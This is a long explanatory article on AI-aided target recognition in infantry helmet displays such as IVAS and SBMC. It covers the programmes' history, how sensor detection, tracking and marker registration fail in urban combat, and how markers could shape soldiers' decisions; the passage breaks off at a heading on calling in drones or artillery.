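# AI Targeting Displays in Infantry Helmets: How They Would Work in Urban Combat and How They Fail

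## Helmet displays for infantry: what exists and what is planned

An AI targeting display for infantry is a visor or a pair of glasses or goggles that lays computer graphics over a soldier's view. Some of those graphics mark possible targets that software has found in camera images. The US Army has paid companies to build headsets of this general kind since 2018. It has closed one programme and opened another, and several firms now advertise headsets with AI built in. Nobody has published a test of a complete system in urban combat.

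As an example of the intended use, a soldier turns a corner into a street of four-storey apartment blocks, and the display draws a thin box around a figure behind a second-floor window forty metres ahead. The soldier has a moment to decide whether to shoot, take cover, warn the squad or keep looking. The box may surround a man with a rifle, a resident holding a broom, or a coat on a hook. The display may also fail to mark a rifleman at the next window.

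Engineers call the software aided target recognition (AiTR). It finds possible targets in sensor images and points them out to a person, who decides what to do. The box is a marker, or cue, which could also be an arrow, a highlight or an icon. A false alarm is a marker on something that is not a target, such as the resident or the coat, and a miss is a real target that the system leaves unmarked.

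"Reliability" has two meanings in this field. Cue reliability is the share of the system's markers that are correct. If a system draws a hundred boxes and eighty of them are on real targets, its cue reliability is 80 percent. This figure leaves out misses, so a system that marked one gunman correctly and overlooked nine others would score 100 percent. Equipment reliability is how long the hardware and software run before something fails, and testers often give it as a mean time between failures. A headset with high equipment reliability can still have low cue reliability, for example if it runs for a month without a crash but puts half its boxes on the wrong people.

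The wearer is also prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without adequately checking the evidence behind it. In the street described above, a soldier might fire because of the box or, less obviously, pass over the next window because it has no box.

### Why cities are hard

Urban fighting makes almost every part of this harder. Ranges are short, often the width of a street or the length of a stairwell, so a soldier has little time between seeing someone and having to act. One apartment block can have dozens of windows on several floors, along with doorways, balconies and a roof edge, and a person may appear at any of them for only a second. Walls, parked cars and rubble block the view, so a camera may catch only a head and a forearm.

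Civilians often stay in their homes during the fighting, and some fighters dress like civilians. Even software that detected every person in the street without error would not identify which of them were targets.

Buildings also block or reflect satellite-navigation signals, so a receiver between tall blocks can be several metres off, and one indoors may get no position at all. A five-metre error hardly matters when the squad on the map is on a distant hillside, but inside a block of flats it puts a teammate in the wrong room, and an error in height puts him on the wrong floor. The same walls weaken the radio links soldiers use to share what they see.

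### From weapon sights to IVAS

Soldiers had part of this equipment before anyone proposed putting AI in it. Some night-vision goggles can show the picture from a rifle's thermal sight, sent over a short-range wireless link, so the soldier can see where the rifle is pointing without raising it to the eye. This is usually called "rapid target acquisition". Makers have since added networking to goggles. L3Harris (2025), which makes the Army's Enhanced Night Vision Goggle-Binocular, describes two-way connections between the goggles, drones and command systems.

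The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was meant to put all of it into one headset. In November 2018 the Army signed an agreement with Microsoft worth up to $22 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026). Microsoft started from its HoloLens, a commercial headset that draws graphics over the wearer's surroundings.

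Each soldier using the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) had a see-through display with thermal and low-light sensors, a computer worn on the body, a data radio and three batteries. The display also had a compass and the Tactical Assault Kit, the Army's map software. This parts list comes from *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, by the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees realistic tests of equipment.

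The Army bought 5,000 units of IVAS 1.0 in 2022 and 5,000 of version 1.1 in 2023. *IVAS* (Markiewicz, 2026) includes a photograph of soldiers wearing upgraded IVAS goggles in an urban raid exercise at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in August 2022. Users of the early versions reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Microsoft redesigned the display for version 1.2 and narrowed its field of view from 70 degrees to 60.

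In February 2025 Microsoft asked the Army to let Anduril take over the contract. Palmer Luckey co-founded Anduril, a defence firm, in 2017 after selling his virtual-reality company, Oculus, to Facebook. The Army agreed to the transfer in April. In the same month it cancelled the operational assessment of version 1.2, stopped all further testing and production of IVAS, and renamed the planned successor Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC).

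Accounts of why IVAS ended differ slightly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that version 1.2 had not adequately fixed complaints about poor low-light performance and weight on the helmet. Users thought the product less useful than the equipment they already had, according to the GAO findings in Military Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026).

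The Army's account is more favorable to the last model. Its spokesperson Ellen Lovett told Nieberg (2026), in *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*, that the first 10,000 sets had unacceptable "operational reliability" (equipment reliability, in the terms above). She said the 1.2 prototypes had improved enough in reliability and low-light performance but cost too much to make in quantity. The two accounts conflict on whether 1.2 was good enough, but in both, the nearly 10,000 older sets go into storage, apart from some that may be used in tests.

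The Army is reusing the 400 or so version 1.2 prototypes as stand-ins for SBMC equipment that does not exist yet, and soldiers have worn them on the mission at the US-Mexico border.

### Soldier Borne Mission Command

In 2025 the Army asked industry for "a fused digital awareness system" for day and night use in units of company size and below, meaning at most a couple of hundred soldiers on foot. That September it awarded $195 million to Rivet, a start-up, and $159 million to Anduril, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025). Elbit Systems of America won a third award, worth $120.5 million, in March 2026, according to the company's announcement, *Elbit America Awarded U.S. Army Contract to Establish a New Class* (Hartley, 2026). All three awards pay for prototypes and are not orders to equip the infantry.

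Anduril's first SBMC headset combines a pair of glasses, developed with Meta and the eyewear maker Oakley, with a separate bar of night-vision and thermal sensors. The bar stays stowed by day and swings down over the glasses at night. The headset also comes with a small computer, a battery and a hand controller. Anduril's Quay Barnett told reporters in August 2026 that the display weighs about 110 grams and that soldiers from the 75th Ranger Regiment had tried the equipment two weeks earlier.

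In DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026), he called the design a good starting point but said the company did not believe it was the right one for night use.

The next version replaces the night arrangement with a digital one, in which the soldier looks at camera images on small high-resolution screens. Barnett said the field of view would be about 70 percent larger than in current night-vision systems. Because the screens already show a computer image, they can also display the graphics from the daytime glasses at night.

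Anduril is to deliver 170 of these prototypes. Barnett first said "several hundred", but the company gave the lower number later the same day. It also said that the earlier sets still belonged to Anduril and did not count as contractual deliveries. Testing should begin in late January or early February 2027. Barnett estimates that the Army could choose a supplier for production in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027, but the Army has not publicly committed to that date. As of August, Anduril was still waiting for the Army's permission to quote the Rangers' opinions.

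Anduril is also using its own money to develop EagleEye, a family of helmets, visors and glasses that it unveiled in October 2025. Overt Defense's *AUSA 2025* reported Luckey's claim that EagleEye would give soldiers "an AI partner embedded in your display". In Majumdar's *Anduril promotes new AI-based combat helmet for Australia*, the head of Anduril's Australian subsidiary said that the company had designed EagleEye to meet the requirements for the Army's SBMC headset and that the Army would test it in 2026. However, features announced for EagleEye may not be in the SBMC prototypes.

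Rivet chose a plainer design, rugged smart glasses called Hard Spec. Its chief executive, Dave Marra, told Military Times that the company had delivered 70 prototypes to the Army by October 2026. Marra began with targeting and navigation for infantry, but he now talks at least as much about showing mechanics the manual page they need. As a longer-term goal, he would also like soldiers to direct drones through the glasses in ordinary speech, for instance by asking one to fly over a hill and send back video of a target there.

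The third supplier, Elbit's former American subsidiary, has changed its name to Twenty-Six Defense since it won its award. *Twenty-Six Defense unveils new soldier-worn tech* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the company showed a lightweight headset called Primex, with low-light and thermal sensors, at the Army's main trade show in October 2026. The company promotes Primex as a cautious design, built from technology that soldiers already use. It already makes one of the Army's night-vision goggles with rapid target acquisition.

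A House subcommittee has asked for a GAO report on how the Army is buying SBMC, to avoid the missteps of IVAS, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army's SBMC Program*. The GAO estimates that a first usable capability will take more than 12 years, Defence Industry Europe reported, which means 2030 or later, counting from 2018.

Anduril has also pitched EagleEye outside the United States. It showed the system at an exhibition in Canberra in November 2025 and named two Australian Army programmes that EagleEye might suit. No order has been announced publicly.

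### Maps, sight pictures and target recognition

Companies advertise three functions of these headsets together as "awareness": showing maps and friendly positions, showing the picture from the weapon sight, and recognising targets. These functions have very different software requirements.

Helmet displays can already show maps and friendly positions, which require no recognition. The computer draws the routes and boundaries people have entered and the last position reported by radio for each teammate. IVAS did this with the same map software that soldiers run on other devices, and soldiers have worn it in exercises and on patrol.

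In its EagleEye release, which the trade magazine Frag Out! reprinted as *Anduril's EagleEye Puts Mission Command and AI Directly into the Warfighter's Helmet*, Anduril promises to show a teammate's exact position inside a building, down to the floor. Fighting in a city requires this precision, but it is the hard part of the problem because satellite positioning works badly indoors. Anduril has published no measurements of how precise the system is there.

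The weapon-sight picture also works in real equipment, including IVAS 1.0 and night-vision goggles already in production. The goggles show a thermal image from the rifle with an aiming point, and the soldier works out what each warm shape is. The feature's name, "rapid target acquisition", is misleading because it suggests that the device acquires the target.

Target recognition differs from both because the software itself suggests that something in view may be a target. Anduril claims an ability of this kind. The Congressional Research Service quotes the company's description of Lattice, the software platform that links Anduril's sensors and headsets, as able to "detect, track, and classify every object of interest in an operator's vicinity". Taken literally, this would mean that Lattice never misses an object of interest, which no detector achieves. Classifying objects is also not enough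 to identify enemies. Software can correctly label each person in a street as a person without showing the soldier which of them are fighting.

In its EagleEye release, Anduril says the system lets soldiers detect and track threats even when buildings stand in the way. Another sensor on the network, such as a drone, must have the threat in view, because the helmet itself cannot see through walls. The display then draws a marker at the reported location. Ernie Basic of Twenty-Six Defense described the same idea to Terrill, saying a soldier can use a drone's feed to see what is happening behind a house.

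An enemy marker in a helmet display does not always come from recognition software. Luckey's list for DefenseScoop of what troops want from SBMC began with the location of all the enemies "that somebody has located". A scout may have entered the marker by hand ten minutes ago, a drone operator may have placed it just now, or software may have produced it from a camera image. Unless the designers distinguish them, all three look alike to the soldier, although they deserve very different amounts of trust. Markers that arrive over a network can also come from an adversary. The Congressional Research Service warns that an adversary who gained control of SBMC could cause it to misidentify people, which could lead to friendly or civilian deaths.

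Anduril says it has run Lattice on IVAS 1.2 headsets and used them together in four exercises with soldiers, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril secures $159 million contract*. This is evidence that the software runs on a headset in the field, but neither the Army nor any of the three suppliers appears to have published how many markers in an SBMC display were right, how many were wrong and how many targets went unmarked.

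A headset could very likely draw boxes around people, since commercial software already does this with video. Identifying armed enemies among the residents of an apartment block, quickly and accurately enough to help, is a much more ambitious claim, and so far only announcements support it.

Anduril is likely to announce more features. Barnett told DefenseScoop that the company would add "advanced software capabilities" to its SBMC equipment in 2027, but did not publicly say what they were. He also said that Anduril was paying for extra sensors and voice control itself, and that he saw great potential in soldiers carrying frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, on their bodies. He said this would go well beyond what the Army originally asked for.

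## How the system turns sensor data into a marked target

Before the display can mark a figure in a second-floor window, a camera has to pick up the figure. Software then has to separate it from the background, label it, track it from one image to the next and draw a box that lines up with it from where the soldier is standing. If any step goes wrong, the soldier sees either no box or a box that looks the same as a correct one.

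When a marker comes from the helmet's own cameras, it starts as a patch of pixels, and the system can draw a box over that patch without calculating the soldier's location. A marker from a drone or a teammate starts as a map coordinate, so the headset needs its own position and the exact direction it is facing to draw the marker in the right place.

The SBMC suppliers do not appear to have published detailed accounts of their software, but the general method is well established, and earlier military prototypes used much of it.

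### From camera image to box

Low-light cameras amplify the available visible and near-infrared light. They show clothing and window frames clearly, but an unlit room may have almost no light to amplify, and a street lamp or muzzle flash can wash out the part of the image around it. Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, so they work in total darkness. Their contrast falls when the background is about as warm as a person, as a concrete wall can be on a summer evening. Most thermal cameras use long-wave infrared, which ordinary window glass blocks, so a man behind a closed window does not appear in the thermal image, though a low-light camera may still show him.

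Developers therefore combine the two pictures. According to Road to VR, Palmer Luckey claims that EagleEye's digital night vision has an 84-degree field of view, with thermal images fused in "to expose hidden threats". To fuse them, the software must align images from separate lenses. If it aligns them badly, a person's thermal outline appears beside their body.

A wider view also leaves fewer pixels on each target. For example, on a thermal camera 640 pixels across with a 40-degree view, a person half a metre wide and 40 metres away covers about 11 pixels. With an 84-degree view, he covers five or six. His rifle, perhaps five centimetres thick, covers about one pixel of thickness in the narrower view and less in the wider one. More pixels or more cameras would help, but would need more computing and more power.

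The next step is detection. A neural network picks out regions of the new image that resemble the objects people marked with boxes in its training images. It can miss a man when only his head and forearm show, or mistake a coat on a hook for a person.

Classification gives the region a label, such as "person", "vehicle" or "rifle". Many networks detect and classify in one pass, but detection errors and classification errors are still different. Mistaking a broom for a rifle is a classification error, because the software found a real object but mislabelled it. This mistake is easy to make when the object is only one pixel thick in the image.

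The network also gives each label a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The score ranks detections, but a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean the label is right 80 percent of the time. Designers choose a threshold, and the display draws a box only for scores above it. With a threshold of 0.7, a rifleman detected at 0.68 gets no box, and the soldier wearing the helmet can't tell that the software nearly marked a target. A detection at 0.71 gets the same box as one at 0.99 unless the designers draw them differently. Lowering the threshold catches some missed targets but adds false alarms.

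The system repeats these steps from scratch for every video frame, perhaps 30 times a second. A tracker links the results by predicting where each box should be in the next frame and pairing it with the nearest new detection. Without this, boxes would flicker on and off. Designers often make the tracker wait for several detections in a row before it draws anything, which suppresses brief false alarms. At 30 frames a second, waiting for five frames takes a sixth of a second, a noticeable part of the time a person may appear at a window.

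Trackers can also assign a label to the wrong person. Suppose a man with a rifle walks behind a parked van and a resident comes out on the other side a moment later. She is close to where the tracker predicted he would be, so the software may continue his track and give her his marker. The error is in the tracking, since the detector correctly found a person both times.

### Where the wearer is looking

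If a marker starts as a map coordinate, the headset also has to estimate the wearer's head pose, which is the position and direction of the head.

Gyroscopes measure how fast the head is turning, and the software adds up the turns to get the current direction. It also adds up small measurement errors, so the estimate drifts. Gravity provides a constant reference for tilt but not for heading, the compass direction the wearer faces. Mithun, Minhas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Cross-View Visual Geo-Localization for Outdoor Augmented Reality* that the drift is therefore mainly in heading and position.

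A magnetic compass could supply the missing reference, but the metal in parked cars and steel-framed buildings disturbs it, as does the soldier's own equipment. Software can also work out heading from successive satellite positions, but the wearer may have to move up to 50 metres first, as Mithun and colleagues point out, and a soldier pinned behind a car cannot do that.

Small heading errors matter because the sideways offset they cause at the target grows with distance. The offset is the distance multiplied by the tangent of the heading error. The values in this table illustrate the geometry and do not describe any particular headset.

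| Angular error | Offset at 10 m | At 20 m | At 50 m | At 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.09 m | 0.17 m | 0.44 m | 0.87 m |
| 1° | 0.17 m | 0.35 m | 0.87 m | 1.75 m |
| 2° | 0.35 m | 0.70 m | 1.75 m | 3.49 m |
| 5° | 0.87 m | 1.75 m | 4.37 m | 8.75 m |

An error of one degree, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, moves a marker about 0.9 metres at a range of 50 metres. That is enough to put the marker on the next window if the windows are close together. If they are farther apart, the marker may land on bare brick between two windows, and the soldier has to guess which one it belongs to.

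The best measured accuracy for a soldier's display comes from ULTRA-Vis, a prototype that Applied Research Associates (ARA) developed for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *Testing and evaluation of a wearable augmented reality system* (Roberts, Menozzi and colleagues, 2013) reported errors below 10 milliradians (about 0.57 degrees), or less than half a metre at 50 metres.

This result came from mountains, even though the "U" in ULTRA-Vis stands for "Urban". The system corrected its heading by matching the skyline in the helmet camera's view to stored terrain data, or the soldier could line up a crosshair with a distant landmark whose coordinates the system held. Without these visual corrections, the prototype performed much like an ordinary commercial navigation unit, though it resisted magnetic disturbance and sudden movement somewhat better. Accuracy also dropped during rapid head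 turns, because the camera could no longer supply good corrections.

ARA's later display software, ARC4, uses the sun's position as well as skylines and landmarks, according to *Augmented reality technology for day/night situational awareness for the dismounted Soldier* (Gans, Roberts and colleagues, 2015). A soldier between two rows of apartment blocks may see neither the skyline nor the sun, and the software can't use the sun at night.

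Mithun and colleagues, at the research institute SRI International, tried a method that suits streets better. Their software unrolls a satellite photograph into a strip that resembles a 360-degree view from a point on the ground. It then slides the features of the helmet camera's image along the strip and takes the position of the best match as the heading. The same comparison helps to find the wearer's location. The method works without a skyline or compass, but the street must still resemble the photograph, which heavy shelling may prevent. It also can't work in a stairwell, because the satellite photograph doesn't show the inside of the building.

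### Losing satellite positioning

Unlike a heading error, a position error shifts markers that came from map coordinates by the same distance at any range. If the headset places the soldier five metres too far to the left, those markers are five metres off for a target 20 metres away and for one 200 metres away. Across a street, that puts the marker on another flat.

*OrienterNet* (2023) describes software that locates a camera on ordinary public maps and reports a test with sensor-equipped glasses in Seattle and Detroit. The glasses' satellite receiver was "extremely noisy" in Seattle because signals bounced off tall buildings before reaching it. Combining data from ten successive moments more than doubled the accuracy of the map-matching software but barely helped the satellite receiver, whose errors were large and biased in a consistent direction. A soldier who waits at a corner for a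 better fix may therefore keep getting the same wrong position.

An enemy can make this worse by jamming or spoofing satellite signals. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter can jam them by drowning them out. Spoofing replaces them with false signals and can be harder to notice, because the receiver still reports a position. After jamming, the headset has to continue from its last good position using gyroscopes and cameras, and its estimate gets worse as the soldier moves. *Evaluating the Effects of Tracker Reliability and Field of View* notes that a dropout can also make a marker's position information disappear for a time.

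ULTRA-Vis warned its wearer when satellite positioning was degraded or magnetic interference was present. Even with a warning, an icon over a particular window still looks precise. *Adapting to Dynamic Registration Errors Using Level of Error (LOE) Filtering* (MacIntyre and Coelho, 2000) proposed changing the graphics as tracking error changed. In a street, such a display could replace the icon with a shaded band across three windows. The band would be less useful for aiming but would show more accurately where the target might be.

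### Reports from drones and other soldiers

ULTRA-Vis took its icons from the soldier's digital radio network, in a message format called Cursor on Target. Each message gives an object's type, its location and the time the report applies to. The headset uses the location to work out a direction, then draws a standard military symbol there, with the distance beside it. The symbol's shape and colour show whether the object is hostile, friendly, neutral or unknown. ARA says ARC4 works with the Tactical Assault Kit, the map software used in IVAS, and with Nett Warrior, an Army system that gives small-unit leaders a shared map.

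A drone calculates a target's coordinates from its own position, height and camera angle. An error in any of these, even a small one in the camera angle, shifts the coordinates on the ground. The soldier's headset then introduces its own errors in position and heading. The two sets of errors may partly cancel or add up, and neither the drone operator nor the soldier can tell which by looking at the icon.

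When several reports arrive, the software has to decide which ones describe the same person. Suppose the drone reports a gunman and the helmet camera detects one three metres from that position, possibly in another room. If the software merges the reports when there are really two men, one will be missing from the display, and if it keeps them separate when there is only one, the display will show a second man who doesn't exist.

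Matching is harder because each sensor and radio link has its own delay. *Managing Latency in Complex Augmented Reality Systems*, by Jacobs, Livingston and State, identifies the differences between these delays as a source of registration error. If the drone's report is a second old and the man is running at four metres a second, the drone's position for him will be four metres away from the helmet camera's, even if both measured him perfectly.

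One mistake can also produce two reports that seem to confirm each other. One soldier's headset marks the resident with the broom as a gunman and shares the marker. A drone operator sees it, looks at the blurred figure in his own video, and enters a marker too. The first soldier now sees two reports. Software can guard against this if every message records the observation it came from, but it cannot undo the first marker's influence on the drone operator.

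Old reports are probably the more common problem. Suppose a scout marks a fighter in a doorway, and the marker goes to the whole squad. The fighter leaves through the back of the building, and a minute later a resident comes to the same doorway. The hostile symbol now appears over the resident because it is attached to a coordinate, not a person. Every device may have worked as designed. If the marker had come from the helmet's own camera, the software would at least have attempted to track the fighter.

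At a walking pace of 1.5 metres a second, the fighter could be 15 metres from the marked position after ten seconds and 90 metres from it after a minute. The system can use the time in the message to fade or delete the symbol, but no cutoff is obviously right. Deleting symbols after 20 seconds would also remove the warning about a sniper who has not moved for an hour. The display could instead show the symbol's age and let the soldier judge, but that gives the soldier another number to read.

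Friendly symbols also go out of date. If jamming cuts the radio link, a teammate's symbol may stay at his last reported position while he moves on to the next room. The soldier then sees the symbol at the old position, and the teammate himself appears as an unmarked figure with a rifle.

### Drawing the marker in time

These steps take time, and the wearer's head keeps moving during them. Holloway's *Registration Error Analysis for Augmented Reality* lists system delay first among the causes of registration error, followed by errors in tracking and calibration, distortion in the optics, and misalignment between the computer's model and the real surroundings. Zheng, in a dissertation on the subject, calls delay the most harmful source of error in displays through which the wearer sees the world directly.

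A soldier who hears a shot may turn his head at, for example, 100 degrees a second. If 50 milliseconds pass between measuring the head's direction and showing the image, the marker is 5 degrees behind, which is about 1.75 metres at a distance of 20 metres. To keep the error under half a degree in the same turn, the total delay would have to be under 5 milliseconds.

Designers have two main ways to reduce the lag. They can predict where the head will be when the image appears, which works well over short intervals but less well when the head suddenly stops turning. They can also draw the image first and shift it at the last moment, using the newest gyroscope reading. Both methods correct for the wearer's movement, but not for the target's movement during the recognition delay. If the detector takes 150 milliseconds, a man running across the street at four metres a second will be 60 centimetres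 beyond where the camera recorded him, so the tracker has to estimate his current position.

There appears to be no published measurement of delay or registration error for an SBMC headset, but position and angle errors have been measured for a see-through headset used in surgical guidance. *SurgNavAR* (2026) reports average errors of about 1.6 to 3.5 millimetres in position and 0.9 to 3.7 degrees in angle for lines that show a path through the body. The errors varied with the calibration method and with the size and type of the printed patterns that the headset used as reference points. The angles describe short lines at arm's length, so they cannot be used directly to estimate errors down a street. The surgical team could also put the printed patterns where it wanted, which a squad entering an unfamiliar building cannot do.

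Registration errors still occur when researchers test headsets over larger areas. *The Impact of Navigation Aids on Search Performance and Object Recall* (2025) studied people searching a large area in a public space. Registration errors spoiled a few trials, which the experimenters abandoned and repeated with a different layout.

How much marker error a wearer can tolerate depends partly on what else they can see. Gottsacker, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Investigating the relationships between user behaviors and tracking factors on task performance*, with 18 people in a room whose walls showed a desert scene. Ten groups of three simulated figures formed a circle around the participant, ten metres away. One figure in each group wore a red armband and the other two wore blue. The headset displayed a red diamond above each figure with a red armband, and the researchers shifted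 the diamonds sideways by 0, 1 or 2 degrees.

At ten metres, a 2-degree offset moves a marker by only 35 centimetres. When participants followed the diamonds alone, this offset significantly increased both the number of blue figures they picked and the number of red figures they missed. Even with no added offset, they made around one error of each kind in a full sweep of ten targets. When they also checked the armbands, the offset had no significant effect on errors. This is encouraging for a careful user, but fighters in a city may wear nothing as clear as an armband. According to the study, nobody knows what error is acceptable for markers on distant objects, although surgeons have a working limit of about 5 millimetres for some tasks.

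### Seeing through glass or through cameras

How the delay looks depends on the type of display. With an optical see-through display, such as smart glasses, the soldier sees the street directly through a lens, and the display adds the graphics as light. Only the graphics are delayed, so when the soldier turns quickly, the marker slides off its target and then catches up. Bright sunlight can also wash out the graphics.

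A video display shows the soldier camera video of the street on screens in front of the eyes. The software can draw the marker directly onto the frame it came from, and Gottsacker and colleagues note that this makes registration simpler. The marker stays aligned with the target in the video, but both appear late, so the soldier sees the box around a man who has already moved.

The difference between optical and video displays matters more when the equipment fails. If an optical display loses power, the soldier loses the markers but can still see through it, as he would through tinted glasses. With a video display, he sees only a black screen and has to move it out of the way, possibly in the dark, before he can see anything else. A frozen picture could be worse for a second or two, because a still image of an empty corridor looks much like a live one.

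Anduril's next SBMC prototype is to use both kinds of display, see-through glasses by day and screens at night. The full-face version of EagleEye relies on cameras to recreate the whole scene, according to Army Recognition's *AUSA 2025*. Its visor also provides ballistic protection, so if the cameras failed, the wearer would presumably have to raise his face armour to see.

According to the same article, makers often design helmets to slip slightly around the head in an impact. This reduces the twisting force on the brain but makes it hard to keep a precise display in place. Anduril redesigned the helmet to limit movement between the head and the optics.

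Mounting the sensors and display separately can create another alignment problem. Road to VR describes an EagleEye arrangement with night sensors on the helmet and the display in a pair of glasses. If the glasses twist by one degree relative to the helmet and nothing measures the twist, it adds a one-degree error to the marker's position. Sweat, a shove against a wall or a badly seated strap could cause such a twist.

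### The weapon sight's picture

The rifle's thermal sight sends video by radio straight to the goggles, with no recognition software in between. The soldier can hold the rifle around a corner and see the street while staying behind the wall.

The goggles can show the sight's picture as an inset in one part of the view. An error in head tracking then does not affect the aim, because the crosshair and the target are in the same picture. The goggles can instead lay the picture over the matching part of the scene, so that a circle of thermal image moves across the street as the rifle moves. This is more natural to use, but the system must track both the rifle and the head, and an error in either shifts the circle.

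The radio link adds delay in both cases. If the rifle swings at 30 degrees a second and the picture is a tenth of a second old, the crosshair trails the barrel by 3 degrees, which is 1.3 metres at a range of 25 metres. This error disappears when the rifle stops, so the danger is greatest for a soldier who fires while still swinging. The link can also drop out, which leaves a soldier who has put only his rifle around the corner with no view of the street.

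This older function may end up in the same eyepiece as networked markers. L3Harris told Munoz, in *Special Report*, that it had connected its Enhanced Night Vision Goggle-Binocular to Anduril's Lattice software and would have an SBMC prototype ready for an Army exercise in the summer of 2026. A soldier wearing such a goggle could see the rifle's crosshair, delayed by only a fraction of a second, next to a hostile symbol placed ten minutes earlier.

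### Power, heat and where the models run

The ULTRA-Vis developers projected that the system's basic functions would need 21.2 watts: 1.2 for the helmet sensors, 8 for the display and 12 for the processor on the soldier's vest. At that rate, a 100 watt-hour battery would last less than five hours. Processors have become much more efficient since 2013, but recognising people in several video streams at once takes far more computation than placing icons from network messages, which was all the prototype had to do.

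All of that power turns into heat. EagleEye puts its computer, battery and radio in a chest plate, according to Army Recognition, and a plate worn against the body on a hot day has few ways to cool down. Processors slow down when they get too hot. If the detector then falls from 30 frames a second to 10, a man running at four metres a second moves 40 centimetres between detections instead of 13. The tracker is then more likely to confuse him with someone else, though the soldier may notice only that the boxes on the display have become a little jumpy.

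Sending the video to a larger computer elsewhere would require a radio link, which may be weak or absent inside a building and which jamming can cut at the moment of contact. The round trip would also delay every box on the display. Nine soldiers each streaming video at 4 megabits a second would need a total of 36 megabits a second, while a marker message needs only a few lines of text. Constant transmission also gives an enemy a signal to locate.

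Army Recognition describes EagleEye as intended for places where links are weak, intermittent or jammed. The models that draw boxes around people in such a headset therefore have to run on equipment the soldier carries. This limits their size, and a smaller model generally recognises less. With the network down, the headset could still mark what its own cameras see, but it would lose new reports from a drone behind a house.

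The same limits apply to the frontier models that Quay Barnett hopes soldiers will one day carry. The largest of these run in data centres today. Soldiers would need either a much smaller model they could wear or a radio link to a data centre, and infantry cannot count on having that link.

### Control by voice and gaze

A soldier with both hands on a rifle cannot easily use a touchscreen. In May 2026, James O'Donnell reported in MIT Technology Review on planned controls that use language models and eye tracking. Rivet also wants drones that respond to ordinary speech, and Anduril is developing voice control with its own money.

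If a soldier gave an order by voice, speech recognition would turn it into text. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, would then turn the text into a command that the drone or map software can carry out, specifying the vehicle, the task and the place. Gunfire or whispering can cause transcription errors. The language model can also produce a valid command that the soldier did not mean. For example, "Look at the second floor" refers to different floors for an American and a British soldier, because Americans call the ground floor the first floor.

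Eye tracking could settle some of these ambiguities. Small cameras record the wearer's pupils, and software estimates where he is looking. When he says "mark that window", the software uses his gaze to identify the window. A one-degree error in the gaze estimate again means about 0.9 metres at 50 metres, plus any registration error. People also look at many things they do not intend to select, and sudden movement draws their eyes involuntarily. Designers therefore usually require a separate action, such as a button press or a spoken word, to confirm the choice.

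Confirmation takes time, and a command needs more of it when a mistake would have worse consequences. A mechanic who gets the wrong manual page loses a few seconds. According to Army Recognition, an EagleEye wearer can use the interface to assign tasks to drones and request fires (artillery or air strikes). Before sending a request for fires, the system could read back the coordinate and show the chosen window. A soldier under fire may still confirm the wrong window without looking closely, and the squad would then receive it as an eyewitness report.

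## The soldier's decisions it would shape, and the rules that govern them

Suppose a squad of nine soldiers has to cross a street at dusk and clear the apartment building on the far side, which means searching it room by room until nobody inside can attack them. The building has four floors and sixteen apartments. Fighters shot at another squad from it an hour ago, and some families are still inside. Each soldier wears a headset that marks people and weapons, and a small drone is filming the street.

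A squad behind cover can take seconds or even minutes to check a marker, but a soldier who has gone through a door may have less than a second.

### Crossing the street

A soldier leans around the corner for three seconds to look at the building. It has 32 windows on this side, which leaves him less than a tenth of a second for each. He has to choose which ones to check, and he would normally start with likely firing positions, such as a broken pane or the only open window in a row.

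A marker makes that choice for him. If it is right, he may find a rifleman he would otherwise have missed. But if he spends two of his three seconds on the marked window, he has only one second for the other 31. Squads normally give each soldier a part of the building to watch. A display that shows everyone the same marker could undo this, because all nine soldiers may look at the same window. Designers could show the marker only to the soldiers watching that part of the building, though the others would probably want to know about a gunman too.

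The soldier at the corner has time to check. He can pull back behind the wall, look again through his rifle's thermal sight, or ask a teammate with a better angle.

The squad leader chooses the route, usually over a few minutes. The map on her display shows the neighbouring squad, and the drone operator has marked a man on a roof to the left. Without the display, she would have to picture all this from radio reports.

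An alley with no red symbols on the map may be empty, or no camera may have covered it. The drone has a good view of the roofs but a poor view of the archway the squad plans to use. The display could shade the areas that cameras have covered in the last minute, but that would add graphics to a map she has to read quickly.

Soldiers also judge a street by things a detector cannot put a box around. British troops learn to notice when something normal is missing, as well as when something abnormal is present. A street with no children on a warm evening may be a warning, but the display would show nothing there.

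### Inside the building

A room in one of these flats may be four metres across. The first soldier through the door sees a figure by the window and has to look at its hands. A marker would take about a third of a second to appear, given the 150-millisecond recognition delay and the five-frame wait used as examples earlier. By then he may already be raising his rifle, and the marker could end his hesitation without giving him any new information.

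The display is more useful before he goes in. If it correctly shows two teammates in the next room, he knows not to fire through the plaster wall. If he uses the rifle sight's picture to look around the door frame, he is less exposed, so he can wait to see whether the object is a broom.

Soldiers may read more into a marker than the recognition software has determined. Suppose the software correctly labels the figure "person". The soldier knows that fighters have used the building, and the headset's maker advertises it as a way to detect threats, so he could easily read the box around the figure as "enemy". The meaning can also change as the squad passes the report on. One soldier reports a marked person on the second floor, and the next tells the squad leader that there is a gunman up there.

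Designers could put a neutral-coloured box around every person. In a building full of families, boxes would then crowd the display, and soldiers would probably ask for a setting that marks only people with weapons. That setting would depend on the software distinguishing a rifle from a broom, and it would make each remaining box look more like a sign that the person is a threat.

An unmarked room can lead to the opposite mistake. Through an open door on the third floor, the display shows a table, a wardrobe and no boxes. The software has found no one in the part of the room within the camera's view, but a man could be standing behind the wardrobe and a child could be under the bed. A soldier who takes the missing box to mean that the room is empty may walk past the man, or may throw in a grenade because he believes there is no one inside to protect.

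Soldiers already mark searched rooms with chalk or a light stick. A display could copy this by showing a room as clear only after a soldier has gone in and reported it clear. Somebody could still move into the room afterwards.

### Calling in a drone or artillery

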